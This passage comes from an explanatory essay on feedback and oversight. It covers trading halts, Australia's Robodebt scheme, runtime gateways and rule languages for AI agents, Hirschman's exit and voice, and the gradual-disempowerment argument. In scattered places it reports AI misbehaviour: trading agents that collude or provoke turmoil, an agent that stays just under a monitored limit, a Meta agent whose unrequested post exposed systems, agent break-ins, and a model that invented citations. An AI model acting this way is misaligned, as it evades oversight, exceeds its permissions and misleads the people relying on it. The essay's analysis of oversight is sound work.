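No one at an exchange had to react as fast as a trading program in any of these episodes, because officials had spent weeks or months choosing a threshold and software compared prices with it continuously. In terms of the e^(pτ) limit, a halt stops the deviation from growing while people catch up, but it does not shorten their delay. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for a discussion, and programs as well as people placed the orders that followed it. A fifteen-minute halt is long enough to telephone clients and look for the cause.

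A trading halt also works only if some traders return with a different view of the price. The main concern about AI in financial markets is that they may not. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on similar models and data could take similar positions and all sell at once under stress. It added that a trading system might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, reported in October 2025 that most of them were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's authorities for waiting and called for stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks.

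The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models. The models relied more on their own information than human participants had, and followed the crowd less. But when instructed to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd when that was profitable. In simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, programs that learned to trade by trial and error behaved like a cartel without communicating. Neither study shows what happens in a real market, where firms combine models with their own data and limits. But if many firms did respond identically, together they would have little more variety than a single trader, and the same sellers would return after a pause.

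Four conditions made the trading halts workable, and they hold only partly for AI agents that act on the open internet.

- A measurable variable. An exchange knows the price at every moment, although 24 August 2015 shows how a badly chosen reference can spoil the measurement. A company that runs agents can count their payments, messages and connections to outside computers, and stop an agent that exceeds a limit. No such count reveals whether a message deceived its reader, and a capable agent that knew the limit could stay just below it.
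- A known safe state. When trading stops, people keep the shares and contracts they have. An agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in two incomplete copies. Its designers have to provide points at which it can stop safely, and a way to undo unfinished work.
- A cheap pause. Fifteen minutes is about 4 per cent of a trading day. Stopping an agent that compares hotel prices costs almost nothing, but stopping one that answers emergency calls could cost lives unless people are ready to take over.
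- One authority over the venue. CME could stop the whole E-mini market because the contract trades nowhere else. The New York Stock Exchange slowed Accenture, and sellers went elsewhere. Chin and colleagues list ineffective placement among the ways an intervention can fail, and this was a clear case.

A developer can stop the agents it hosts, as some have done, but cannot recall a published model. Cloud providers, payment companies and large websites could each set automatic limits, but an agent blocked by one could still try another. The exchanges closed a similar gap after 2010 by adopting the same trading halts and price bands under the SEC's supervision. No regulator has comparable power over all the services that an AI agent can reach.

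## Algorithmic regulation and Australia's automated debt scheme

When an exchange halts trading, software applies a rule that officials wrote beforehand. In 2013 Tim O'Reilly, an American publisher of computer books, proposed that governments regulate much more of life with software and let the software change the rules as results come in. He called this algorithmic regulation. In 2015 the Australian government began using software to reclaim welfare payments. The government wrongly demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and took more than four years to stop.

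### O'Reilly's four requirements

O'Reilly set out his idea in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter of the collection *Beyond Transparency*. He began with devices and services that already regulate something, such as an aeroplane's autopilot, the electronics that adjust a car's mix of fuel and air, and the filters that keep spam out of a mailbox. In his account, the successful ones have four things in common:

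1. Their designers understand the desired outcome well.
2. They measure in real time whether they are achieving it.
3. Their rules, or algorithms, make adjustments as new data arrive.
4. From time to time, someone checks more deeply whether the rules themselves are right.

The periodic check is a second loop that corrects the first, which is what Ashby's miswired autopilot needed.

Of all public bodies, O'Reilly thought central banks came closest to algorithmic regulation. He argued that most regulators check whether people follow the rules but rarely check whether the rules work. He wanted legislatures to write broad laws containing goals, rights and limits, and officials to update detailed regulations constantly, as programmers update code. His model was Google, which moves a search result down if many users click on it and come straight back to try another. The SEC used software to pick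 out hedge funds with suspiciously good returns, but then spent a long time investigating and negotiating each case.

Some of his suggestions were modest, such as routinely calculating what a government website costs per user. A US government job site for veterans cost $5 million a year and had a couple of hundred users, or about $25,000 per user, and an official told him that nobody routinely calculated this. Other suggestions went much further. He imagined automatic tickets for every speeding driver, combined with a speed limit that changes with traffic and weather.

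He also thought passengers' ratings could replace much taxi regulation, and wrote that in some car-sharing services they had already done so, "seemingly with no ill effect". But passengers can't rate what they can't see, such as a driver's insurance. Uber also had better sensors than its regulators, and The New York Times reported in 2017 that the company had avoided regulation by using its data to identify city inspectors and show them a fake version of its app.

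### Critics and replies

The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the proposal in a 2014 essay, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*. He argued that it addresses effects, not causes. One of his examples was an Italian system that compares people's spending with their declared income, which may catch a shopkeeper who hides cash but does nothing about companies that move profits abroad. He also objected that the proposal treats political conflict as a lack of data, and called the result "politics without politics".

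In another essay that year, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, Morozov wrote that O'Reilly and Stafford Beer both believed in collecting as much relevant data as possible. That is unfair to Beer, whose filter in Chile's Project Cybersyn discarded most of the data before anyone in Santiago saw it.

O'Reilly can reply that politics has a place in his scheme because legislatures choose the goals. Tim McCormick challenged this in a February 2014 exchange with him, asking how anyone could have a deep understanding of the desired outcome of a "wicked problem", a term from a 1973 essay for problems on which people's values conflict. People may all want safe roads but disagree about how many extra minutes of travel a safer speed is worth. The software needs a number for this trade-off, so whoever enters it makes a political decision.

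In a 2018 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung classified algorithmic regulation systems by whether they apply a fixed standard or revise it, whether they react to past conduct or predict future conduct, and whether they act by themselves or recommend an action to a person. These distinctions give eight types. The SEC's hedge-fund software reacts to past conduct and recommends an action, while O'Reilly's variable speed limit with automatic tickets revises its standard, reacts to past conduct and acts by itself. Yeung doubted whether those who set the goals had the authority to do so, and whether people would get reasons and a hearing before a system acted against them. She was especially worried about predictive systems, because an agency may penalise people for resembling others who broke a rule.

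In a 2015 article, Medina compared algorithmic regulation with Cybersyn. She argued that researchers have to study such a system together with the institutions that build and use it, because they can't tell from the code alone whom it serves. Her evidence from Chile supports this, since the waiting periods meant to protect firms from the centre seem to have existed only in the design.

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt argued in 2018 that the problem lies in turning law into code at all. People can dispute in court what the words of a legal rule mean in their case. Programmers who turn the rule into code have to pick one meaning in advance, and the code then applies it to everyone. A fair hearing about the facts does not solve this, because people also need to be able to contest what the rule means. Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson*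 (2014) makes the more practical point that someone penalised by a bug in secret software has no real appeal because they cannot find the bug.

O'Reilly had already answered part of this. He wanted governments to keep data that outsiders can audit and to test results against the original goal, much as Google pays tens of thousands of people to judge its search results. In *Opening up open data*, a McKinsey interview, he added that people must understand who owns the rules that guide them, and that the strongest security protocols stay secure even when everyone knows how they work. Defenders of algorithmic regulation can also point out that human officials are not always fair. A speed camera treats drivers more equally than a police officer who stops whoever happens to pass.

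These are good replies when outsiders can check the results or go elsewhere. O'Reilly noted that users can switch to Bing if Google's results get worse. Australians on benefits, however, have only Centrelink, the government's payment service.

### How averaging produced false debts

The amount of most Australian benefits depends on a person's income in each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings fortnightly. The tax office had records of what each person's employers had paid over a longer period, usually a year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, wanted to use these records to find people who had earned more than they reported. Its scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the department's successor.

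The software divided a person's yearly pay evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures. If the person did not reply, or could not find enough payslips, the software treated the average as the true income, calculated an overpayment and issued a demand for repayment. The department could then take the money from the person's tax refund or bank account, and it also used private debt collectors.

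A simplified example with invented figures shows the error. Suppose a recipient gets $500 a fortnight, may earn up to $400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned above that. Ann works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then stops to study and claims the benefit from January to June. Ben works the whole tax year, claims the same benefit from January and hides his wages.

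| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per fortnight, July–December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Pay per fortnight, January–June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Pay for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| True overpayment, January–June | $0 | $3,900 |
| Debt by averaging | $3,900 | $3,900 |

At an income of $1,000, the recipient loses half of $600, or $300 a fortnight, which comes to $3,900 over the 13 fortnights from January to June. Ben owes that money and Ann owes nothing, but their yearly totals are the same, so no calculation based on the yearly total alone can show which of them owes the debt.

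Ann's case resembles that of Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for six months before she began to study, and whose lawsuit forced the government to admit that the method was unlawful. Such cases were common. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed the government's own data for the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that sat in 2022 and 2023. He reported in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, under 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5 per cent of those on unemployment and student payments and 5 to 10 per cent of those on payments to parents. More than 80 per cent of those with variable incomes had periods when their income was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

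Under the old procedure, a compliance officer looked into each discrepancy and could ask the employer for details. Staff handled about 20,000 cases a year this way. In late 2016, the department was sending roughly that many letters a week. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the scheme's first online version. Recipients now had to do the checking, and some needed payslips from as far back as 2010.

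In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy found that the government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people who had needed income support, an average of about A$2,000 each. Other counts of those wrongly pursued are higher, such as the 526,000 in Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*. The inquiry found that the scheme had led to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

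### Warnings without effect

The government received its first warning before the scheme began. The dates come from the court's judgment and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may be unlawful | Sends the scheme to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 without mentioning averaging or the legal problem |
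| Late 2016 | Public criticism of wrong debts | Pauses the scheme in January 2017, then resumes it |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, investigates | Officials withhold information, and in April the Ombudsman finds the scheme lawful |
| By May 2017 | About 29 tribunal decisions reject averaged debts | Neither changes the method nor appeals |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finds parts of the method unlawful | Stops raising debts from averages alone in November |

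The tribunal had the right information but little influence over the scheme. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt, and the department went on sending the same letters to others. The tribunal did not publish its first-level social security decisions, so the next applicant's lawyer might not know of them. Justice Murphy wrote that the government could have spared people the hardship if it had heeded the tribunal or asked a court to settle the question.

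The Ombudsman had more influence but depended on officials for information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. It cleared the other four people it investigated. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

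In 2021, Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later compelled witnesses to testify and reached a different conclusion. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes on "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light".

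Compensation took longer still. The government began refunds in July 2020, five years after the scheme's launch, and the court approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. The claimants reopened the case with evidence from the inquiry, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or up to A$548 million with costs. A court approved that settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which appears to include about A$1 billion in unpaid debts that the government cancelled. By the autumn of 2026 the government was preparing a law to exempt the compensation from tax (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), and the firm that had financed the lawsuit was appealing over its share (Caulfield, 2026,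 *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

*Governance of AI and by AI* (Kleiner, 2026) distinguishes an inner loop, in which organisations use algorithms, from an outer loop, in which society oversees them. The framework is conceptual and still untested, but it describes Robodebt well. The inner loop could turn a mismatch in the records into a debt within weeks, while the outer loop took more than four years to stop the scheme.

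### The idea or its execution?

Ministers' clear goal was savings, and they expected the scheme to raise about A$1.7 billion. If they had aimed to pay everyone the correct amount, the department would have looked for underpayments too. The scheme's sensors were yearly records up to five years old. The amount of money recovered did not measure accuracy, because the accounts did not show whether the people who paid had actually owed the money. *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, published by iTnews, quotes the Royal Commission as calling the system "extremely rigid", since its rules did not adjust to data and changed only when someone rewrote them. Reviews took place, but officials who wanted the scheme to continue could mislead the reviewers.

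Robodebt therefore failed all four of O'Reilly's requirements, and his defenders can argue that we can learn nothing from it about a system that meets them. Nataliya Ilyushina, an economist quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, similarly thinks that people misjudged what the machine could do, and that the machine itself did not fail. Later events partly support this view. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, and Centrelink has used these reports since 2020. With such data, software could have told Ann from Ben.

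But suppose the department had met all four requirements while still pursuing savings. It would measure repayments daily, and the software would adjust its letters to bring in more. If people with poor English, no lawyer and no old payslips paid sooner and complained less, the software might send them more letters. A periodic review would find that the rules worked as expected. By Goodhart's law, repayments would become a worse sign of real debts as the software got better at collecting repayments.

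The case is therefore evidence against O'Reilly's list of requirements for success as well as against the department. He asked for auditable data and for tests against the original goal, but only as safeguards against abuse. Robodebt suggests that both belong on the list, along with a way for one successful appeal to change the rule for everyone in the same position.

Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would repair such channels. They include a system for telling senior officials about important tribunal decisions, better ways for frontline staff to report problems, a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers that the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and the Ombudsman. Progress on automation has been slower.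 iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted that it should consider new laws, but an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that nothing had changed more than two years after the inquiry.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney judges that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. He had ruled against averaged debts as a tribunal member.

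### Governments and language models

Governments have since begun to use language models to write and review rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to draft and revise laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that a US government team wanted to use an AI tool to help abolish about half of roughly 200,000 federal regulations. The housing department had already used it on more than a thousand sections of its rules, and an employee there said the tool had misread the law in several places. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US transport department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its chief lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect.

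O'Reilly wanted officials to revise rules when measurements show that the rules don't work. These projects shorten drafting but don't measure what a rule does once it is in force, so none of them is algorithmic regulation in his sense. The American projects also give the public, the agencies' own lawyers and the courts, which are slower parts of the loop, more text to check in the same time.

The British government tested a narrower use in 2025. Its tool, Consult, sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and identified nearly the same themes as officials who did the work by hand. Such a comparison is possible when people can repeat the task, but it would be much harder for a tool that decides which regulations a country no longer needs.

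In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded its fee for an Australian government report on the software that automates welfare penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte had used a language model, and the report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a judge in the Amato case. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government published the report.

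### Enforcing policy on AI agents

Other proposals would use software to regulate AI itself, on the ground that people are too slow. In an attack that a security firm documented, the intruder moved from one computer to the next within 27 seconds, and no one can read an alert, judge it and cut off access in that time. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) therefore proposes a gateway between a company's AI systems and everything they can reach. The gateway would check each prompt, answer and action and, in less than a tenth of a second, allow it, change it, block it or pass it to a person. It would also keep a record that nobody could secretly alter, and a learning system would recommend changes to the rules.

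Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi have not built or deployed this system. They checked the design on paper against three past incidents, and most of their figures on AI failures come from industry surveys. In one of their examples, from March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted unrequested advice on an internal forum, which led to engineers gaining access to systems they were not supposed to see. A gateway that blocks all unrequested posts would have prevented this, but one that looks for dangerous actions might have let the post through, since posting advice is normally harmless.

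Researchers have tested simpler versions. *AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, describes a language for writing rules that a program enforces while an agent works, such as a rule that the agent must ask before deleting a file. In experiments, these rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe runs by agents that execute code, and the checks took milliseconds. Rules written by a language model for simulated household robots caught about 71 per cent of the risky actions. The researchers had already labelled the test tasks safe or unsafe. A company would also have to deal with cases where its own staff disagree about whether an action is safe.

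Those actions would go to a person, which brings back the delay. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and the gateway passes on one in a hundred, people have 100 cases to decide every hour. At two minutes each, that is 200 minutes of work, so at least four people must be on duty at all times. With fewer, the queue grows, and the company has to choose what happens to cases that nobody has reviewed. It can hold them all back, which makes the agents less useful, or let them through after a time limit, which treats the lack of a review as approval. The Australian department similarly treated a recipient's failure to reply as proof of the debt.

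## Exit and voice in East Germany and in oil-funded states

Australians who received false debt notices could not switch to another welfare office, and for years their complaints changed nothing. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described these two ways of reacting to decline. Dissatisfied people can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain, organise and protest, which he called voice. Both give feedback to whoever runs the firm, school or country.

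### Two signals of decline

Exit carries little information. A baker who loses forty of two hundred customers learns that something is wrong, but not whether the problem is the bread or the prices. A customer who complains can tell the baker that the rolls are stale on Mondays, but complaining takes time and often works only if others join in.

Hirschman thought that exit works best when a firm has both alert and inert customers. When quality drops, the alert ones leave, which signals the problem to the firm, and revenue from the inert ones keeps it open until the repair takes effect. If all customers left at once, the firm would fail before it could fix anything, and if none left, it would not notice the decline.

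Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where lorries took freight from the state railway even over distances at which rail should have had the advantage. The railway didn't improve, because the treasury covered its losses, so losing customers barely affected its managers, and the customers who would have fought hardest for better service had left. Similarly, parents who move their children from a declining public school to a private one stop pressing the public school to improve.

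Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people stay somewhat longer than they otherwise would, in the hope of changing things from inside. It gives voice time to work, as long as the people in charge still believe the loyal might leave. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that loyalty was a filler that could explain any outcome. He also pointed out that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, so a person can do both or neither. Slaves in Cuba did both after an 1880 statute gave their owners certain duties. They brought charges against owners who broke it, and many won their freedom that way.

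### What the receiver stands to lose

The Nigerian managers received plenty of feedback but had no reason to act on it. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models this problem as a game between a government and a citizen. The government takes something worth 1 from the citizen, for instance through a new tax. The citizen can leave, accept the loss or complain. If the citizen complains, the government either returns what it took or refuses. If it refuses, the citizen can still leave.

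Let L be the value to the government of keeping the citizen. If the citizen would leave when refused, the government gets L by giving way and 1 by refusing, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. If the citizen would stay regardless, the government gets 1 + L by refusing, so it never gives way.

| | Government needs the citizen (L above 1) | Government can do without (L below 1) |
|---|---|---|
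| Citizen would leave | Gives the money back | Keeps the money and loses the citizen |
| Citizen would stay | Ignores the complaint | Ignores the complaint |

A government that foresees a credible threat will not impose the tax. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, and the family hardly needed to complain.

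The conclusion that voice has power only if the speaker can exit goes too far. The game-theoretic model behind it begins after people have solved the problem of organising, and having no way out can lead people to organise. In Cochabamba, Bolivia, water bills rose steeply after a private consortium took over the supply in 1999. Nobody can do without water, and few families could move away. Residents blocked the roads until the government cancelled the contract in April 2000. The protesters stayed in the country but made it harmful for the government to ignore them. Strikes and elections do the same, so the more general condition for voice to have power is that the government loses something by refusing.

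### East Germany until 1989

Until 1961 East Germans could leave through Berlin, and about 2.7 million did. In June 1953 strikes and demonstrations spread to hundreds of towns, and Soviet tanks ended them. The government survived both exit and voice because it relied on Soviet soldiers, who would not emigrate or join a strike. But it needed doctors, engineers and skilled workers, and in August 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to keep them.

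Afterwards the East German government let selected people out. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* analyses data from more than 20,000 pages of emigration applications in the state archives. Active opponents were more likely to get permission, although the state also punished them for applying. Pensioners could leave more easily than other people, and professionals less easily. The government was thus letting out people who cost it money or made trouble and keeping those whose work it needed.

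All this agrees with Hirschman's 1970 view that exit weakens voice, as does an older German case. More than a million Germans emigrated to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice*, a statistical study of this emigration, found that places with more emigration between 1848 and 1854 gave the Nazi Party a somewhat larger share of the vote eight decades later. Emigration waves with economic motives had no such effect. The link is modest, since each additional standard deviation of emigration went with an increase of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations in the Nazi vote, and much else happened in those places in between.

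In East Germany, exit and voice grew together in 1989. On 11 September Hungary let East Germans cross freely into Austria, and thousands left within days. Others camped in the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague until they were allowed to go west by train. On 3 October the East German government closed the border with Czechoslovakia to people without a visa, and the next night crowds fought the police at Dresden station, which the refugee trains were due to pass through. In Leipzig the Monday demonstrations grew from about a thousand people in early September to about 70,000 on 9 October, when the security forces held back. Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, resigned nine days later, and on 9 November the Wall opened. About 340,000 people, about 2 per cent of the population, left that year.

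### Hirschman revises his model

The sociologist Detlef Pollack, who watched the events in Leipzig closely, pointed out that they contradicted Hirschman's idea that exit and voice work against each other. Hirschman accepted this in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) and described a more complicated relation, in which private flight and public protest combined to bring down the regime. People who had each decided alone to leave met in embassies and on railway platforms and found that they were part of a crowd. Those at home saw on West German television how many others had had enough.

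The demonstrators' slogans show how close exit and voice had come to each other. Some shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman was a threat that the government would not get rid of them so easily. A Berlin newspaper reported in September that those who wanted to leave and those who wanted to reform the country were marching separately. By October, groups surrounded by police were also shouting "We want out" to demand a way through the cordon.

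In 2003, Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested the relation between exit and voice by comparing how many people had left each East German county with how much protest took place there in 1989. Protest rose with emigration up to a point, then fell where emigration was very heavy. They argued that people who remained could see from the departures that others shared their discontent, but also lost the friends and colleagues with whom they would have gone to a demonstration.

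A toy calculation shows why two such effects make protest rise and then fall as more people leave. Let *e* be the share of a circle of friends that has left. Suppose the will to protest is proportional to *e*, and the ability to organise is proportional to the share of pairs of friends who are both still there, roughly (1 − *e*)². The product *e*(1 − *e*)² is 0.08 when a tenth have left, peaks at 0.15 when a third have left, and falls to 0.06 when seven tenths have left. Only the shape of the curve is meaningful, because nobody has measured these quantities.

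A comparison of counties cannot rule out that a third factor, such as a visibly decaying city centre, drove both emigration and protest. The study also explains where people protested better than it explains why the government fell. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) extended the analysis to the whole revolution. Poland and Hungary left communism in the same year without mass flight, and in all three countries it mattered that the Soviet Union no longer sent tanks.

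The East German government's sensor was its security service, the Stasi, which had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informants and reported discontent in great detail. But the leaders used the reports to identify enemies rather than to change policy. Ignoring the reports became more damaging in 1989, because hospitals and factories were losing staff every week and no foreign army would keep the government in power without its citizens' consent. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* connects the revolution with Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer who held that tyrants have only the power their subjects give them.

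### Governments that live on oil

La Boétie's argument fails if the ruler can get money and soldiers elsewhere. Suppose one government raises 90 of every 100 units of its revenue by taxing people's work, while another raises 10 that way and 90 from oil. In both countries, people demand a reform that would cost the government 20, and half of them stop working for a year. The first government loses 45 and would do better to give in, while the second loses only 5 and can wait for the strike to end.

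Political scientists call a state that lives on income such as oil revenue a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities, such as crops, did not. Ross found at least limited support for each of three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, they can pay for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil may not bring the education and city jobs that help people organise elsewhere.

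Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed in 2011 that oil makes countries more authoritarian. Countries with oil differ from those without it in many ways, and a state's inability to collect taxes might explain both its dependence on oil and its dictatorship. So they compared each country with its own past, using data that go back as far as 1800, and measured how much of each government's revenue came from resources. Rising dependence on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their calculations it went with slightly more democracy.

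Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect had changed during the long period. Foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the fields and took the profits. From about then, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) separated two questions that most earlier studies had mixed, and found that dependence on resources lowers the chance that an autocracy becomes democratic but has no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survives. In the same year, Anar Ahmadov pooled the earlier statistical studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy on average, stronger in some regions than in others.

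A handful of studies still call the curse illusory, as Ross acknowledges in a later review, *Politics of the resource curse*. On balance, the evidence supports the limited claim that since the 1970s oil money has helped dictators stay in power. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, has remained one.

Even an oil state needs the people who pump the oil. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million within weeks. They were a tiny part of the population, but most of the government's income depended on their work, and the strike helped bring him down a few months later.

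### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society step by step, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Part of the argument is that every state might come to resemble an oil state if AI took over most work.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states give people what they want fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, boycotts and strikes. The other is that these systems need people in order to run. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate control, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it.

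The economy is the clearest example. In the United States, wages and salaries have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Farmers and hauliers supply people with coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose out to firms that don't, and less money reaches the people whose spending steered production.

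The argument about states closely follows the research on oil. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to shoot, and many in the Soviet bloc's last months did or might have done so. Automated forces would not refuse. Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it therefore tended to die with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read texts could keep such an ideology going without believers.

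Their last steps concern the links between the three systems. People hope that a healthy system will check a sick one, as governments regulate markets. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- The same links can carry harm. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both governments and public opinion.
- A remedy can shift the burden. If the state supports everyone who has lost work to AI, people depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on their taxes.
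- The pressure is the same everywhere. Companies, ministries and lonely people each have their own good reason to use more AI, so no system stands outside the trend.

People might remain rich but be unable to influence what happens. In the worst case, they could not afford food, land or energy because AI firms would outbid them. Wages may also give no warning until shortly before they collapse. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from two economists, wages rise for some time while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. The paper therefore proposes other measures, such as the share of large corporate decisions that AI systems make, but says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

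### Brakes the argument leaves out

The feedback loops in this account all amplify, which is Jedlička's (2026) main criticism, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. He argues that they extrapolate current trends and treat people as onlookers. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers did in the 1830s. He also expects institutions to shape the course of events differently, so outcomes in the European Union, China and the United States may differ considerably. The largest upheaval might even come before advanced AI, caused by the expectation that it is coming.

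Jedlička is right that corrective feedback is missing, and the omission matters most in the early stages, when strikes still do damage and soldiers are still human. But his examples show that people resist, not that resistance works. The machine breakers lost, and he says himself that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Resistance also has to be strong enough. In the weighted average that described the overheated hall, the temperature still rises if people push harder but the automated system gains strength faster.

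Some forms of influence never depended on work. Pensioners in democracies can't strike, but few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. East Germany, which had no free elections, was glad to see its pensioners leave. Ownership doesn't depend on work either. A retired teacher with savings in shares receives dividends, and courts protect the property of infants. Norway's oil fund belongs to the state on behalf of all its citizens.

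Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes, shares and judgments count only while someone enforces them, and that enforcers have so far been people with relatives and consciences. They also follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers granted political rights largely because they needed taxes and soldiers. If that need created the rights, the rights may disappear when the need ends. Established democracies that came to live on resource income mostly kept their elections, which is evidence against this. The evidence from oil states is less reassuring for people in dictatorships, and these states have never been able to replace their judges, clerks and police officers with machines. Ownership is also very unequal, so a society that relied on dividends alone would give many people almost no say.

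### Leverage inside the AI companies

The employees of AI companies are in a position similar to that of the Iranian oil workers, because there are few of them and a great deal of money and power depends on what they do. In July 2026 employees of AI firms published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Such a letter is a form of voice, and companies read it carefully because its signatories could resign and easily find work elsewhere.

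Employees' threats to leave can be powerful. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days of his dismissal. The employees were demanding his return rather than more caution, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale. The effect of the 2026 letter is harder to isolate, because the pauses companies announced later that summer followed break-ins by their own AI agents.

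Resignation also has the drawback that Hirschman saw in the schools. Those most worried about safety may leave first, and those who remain may be more compliant. Their departure can also add a competitor to the AI race. In 2021, a group that had left OpenAI, partly over how to develop AI safely, founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

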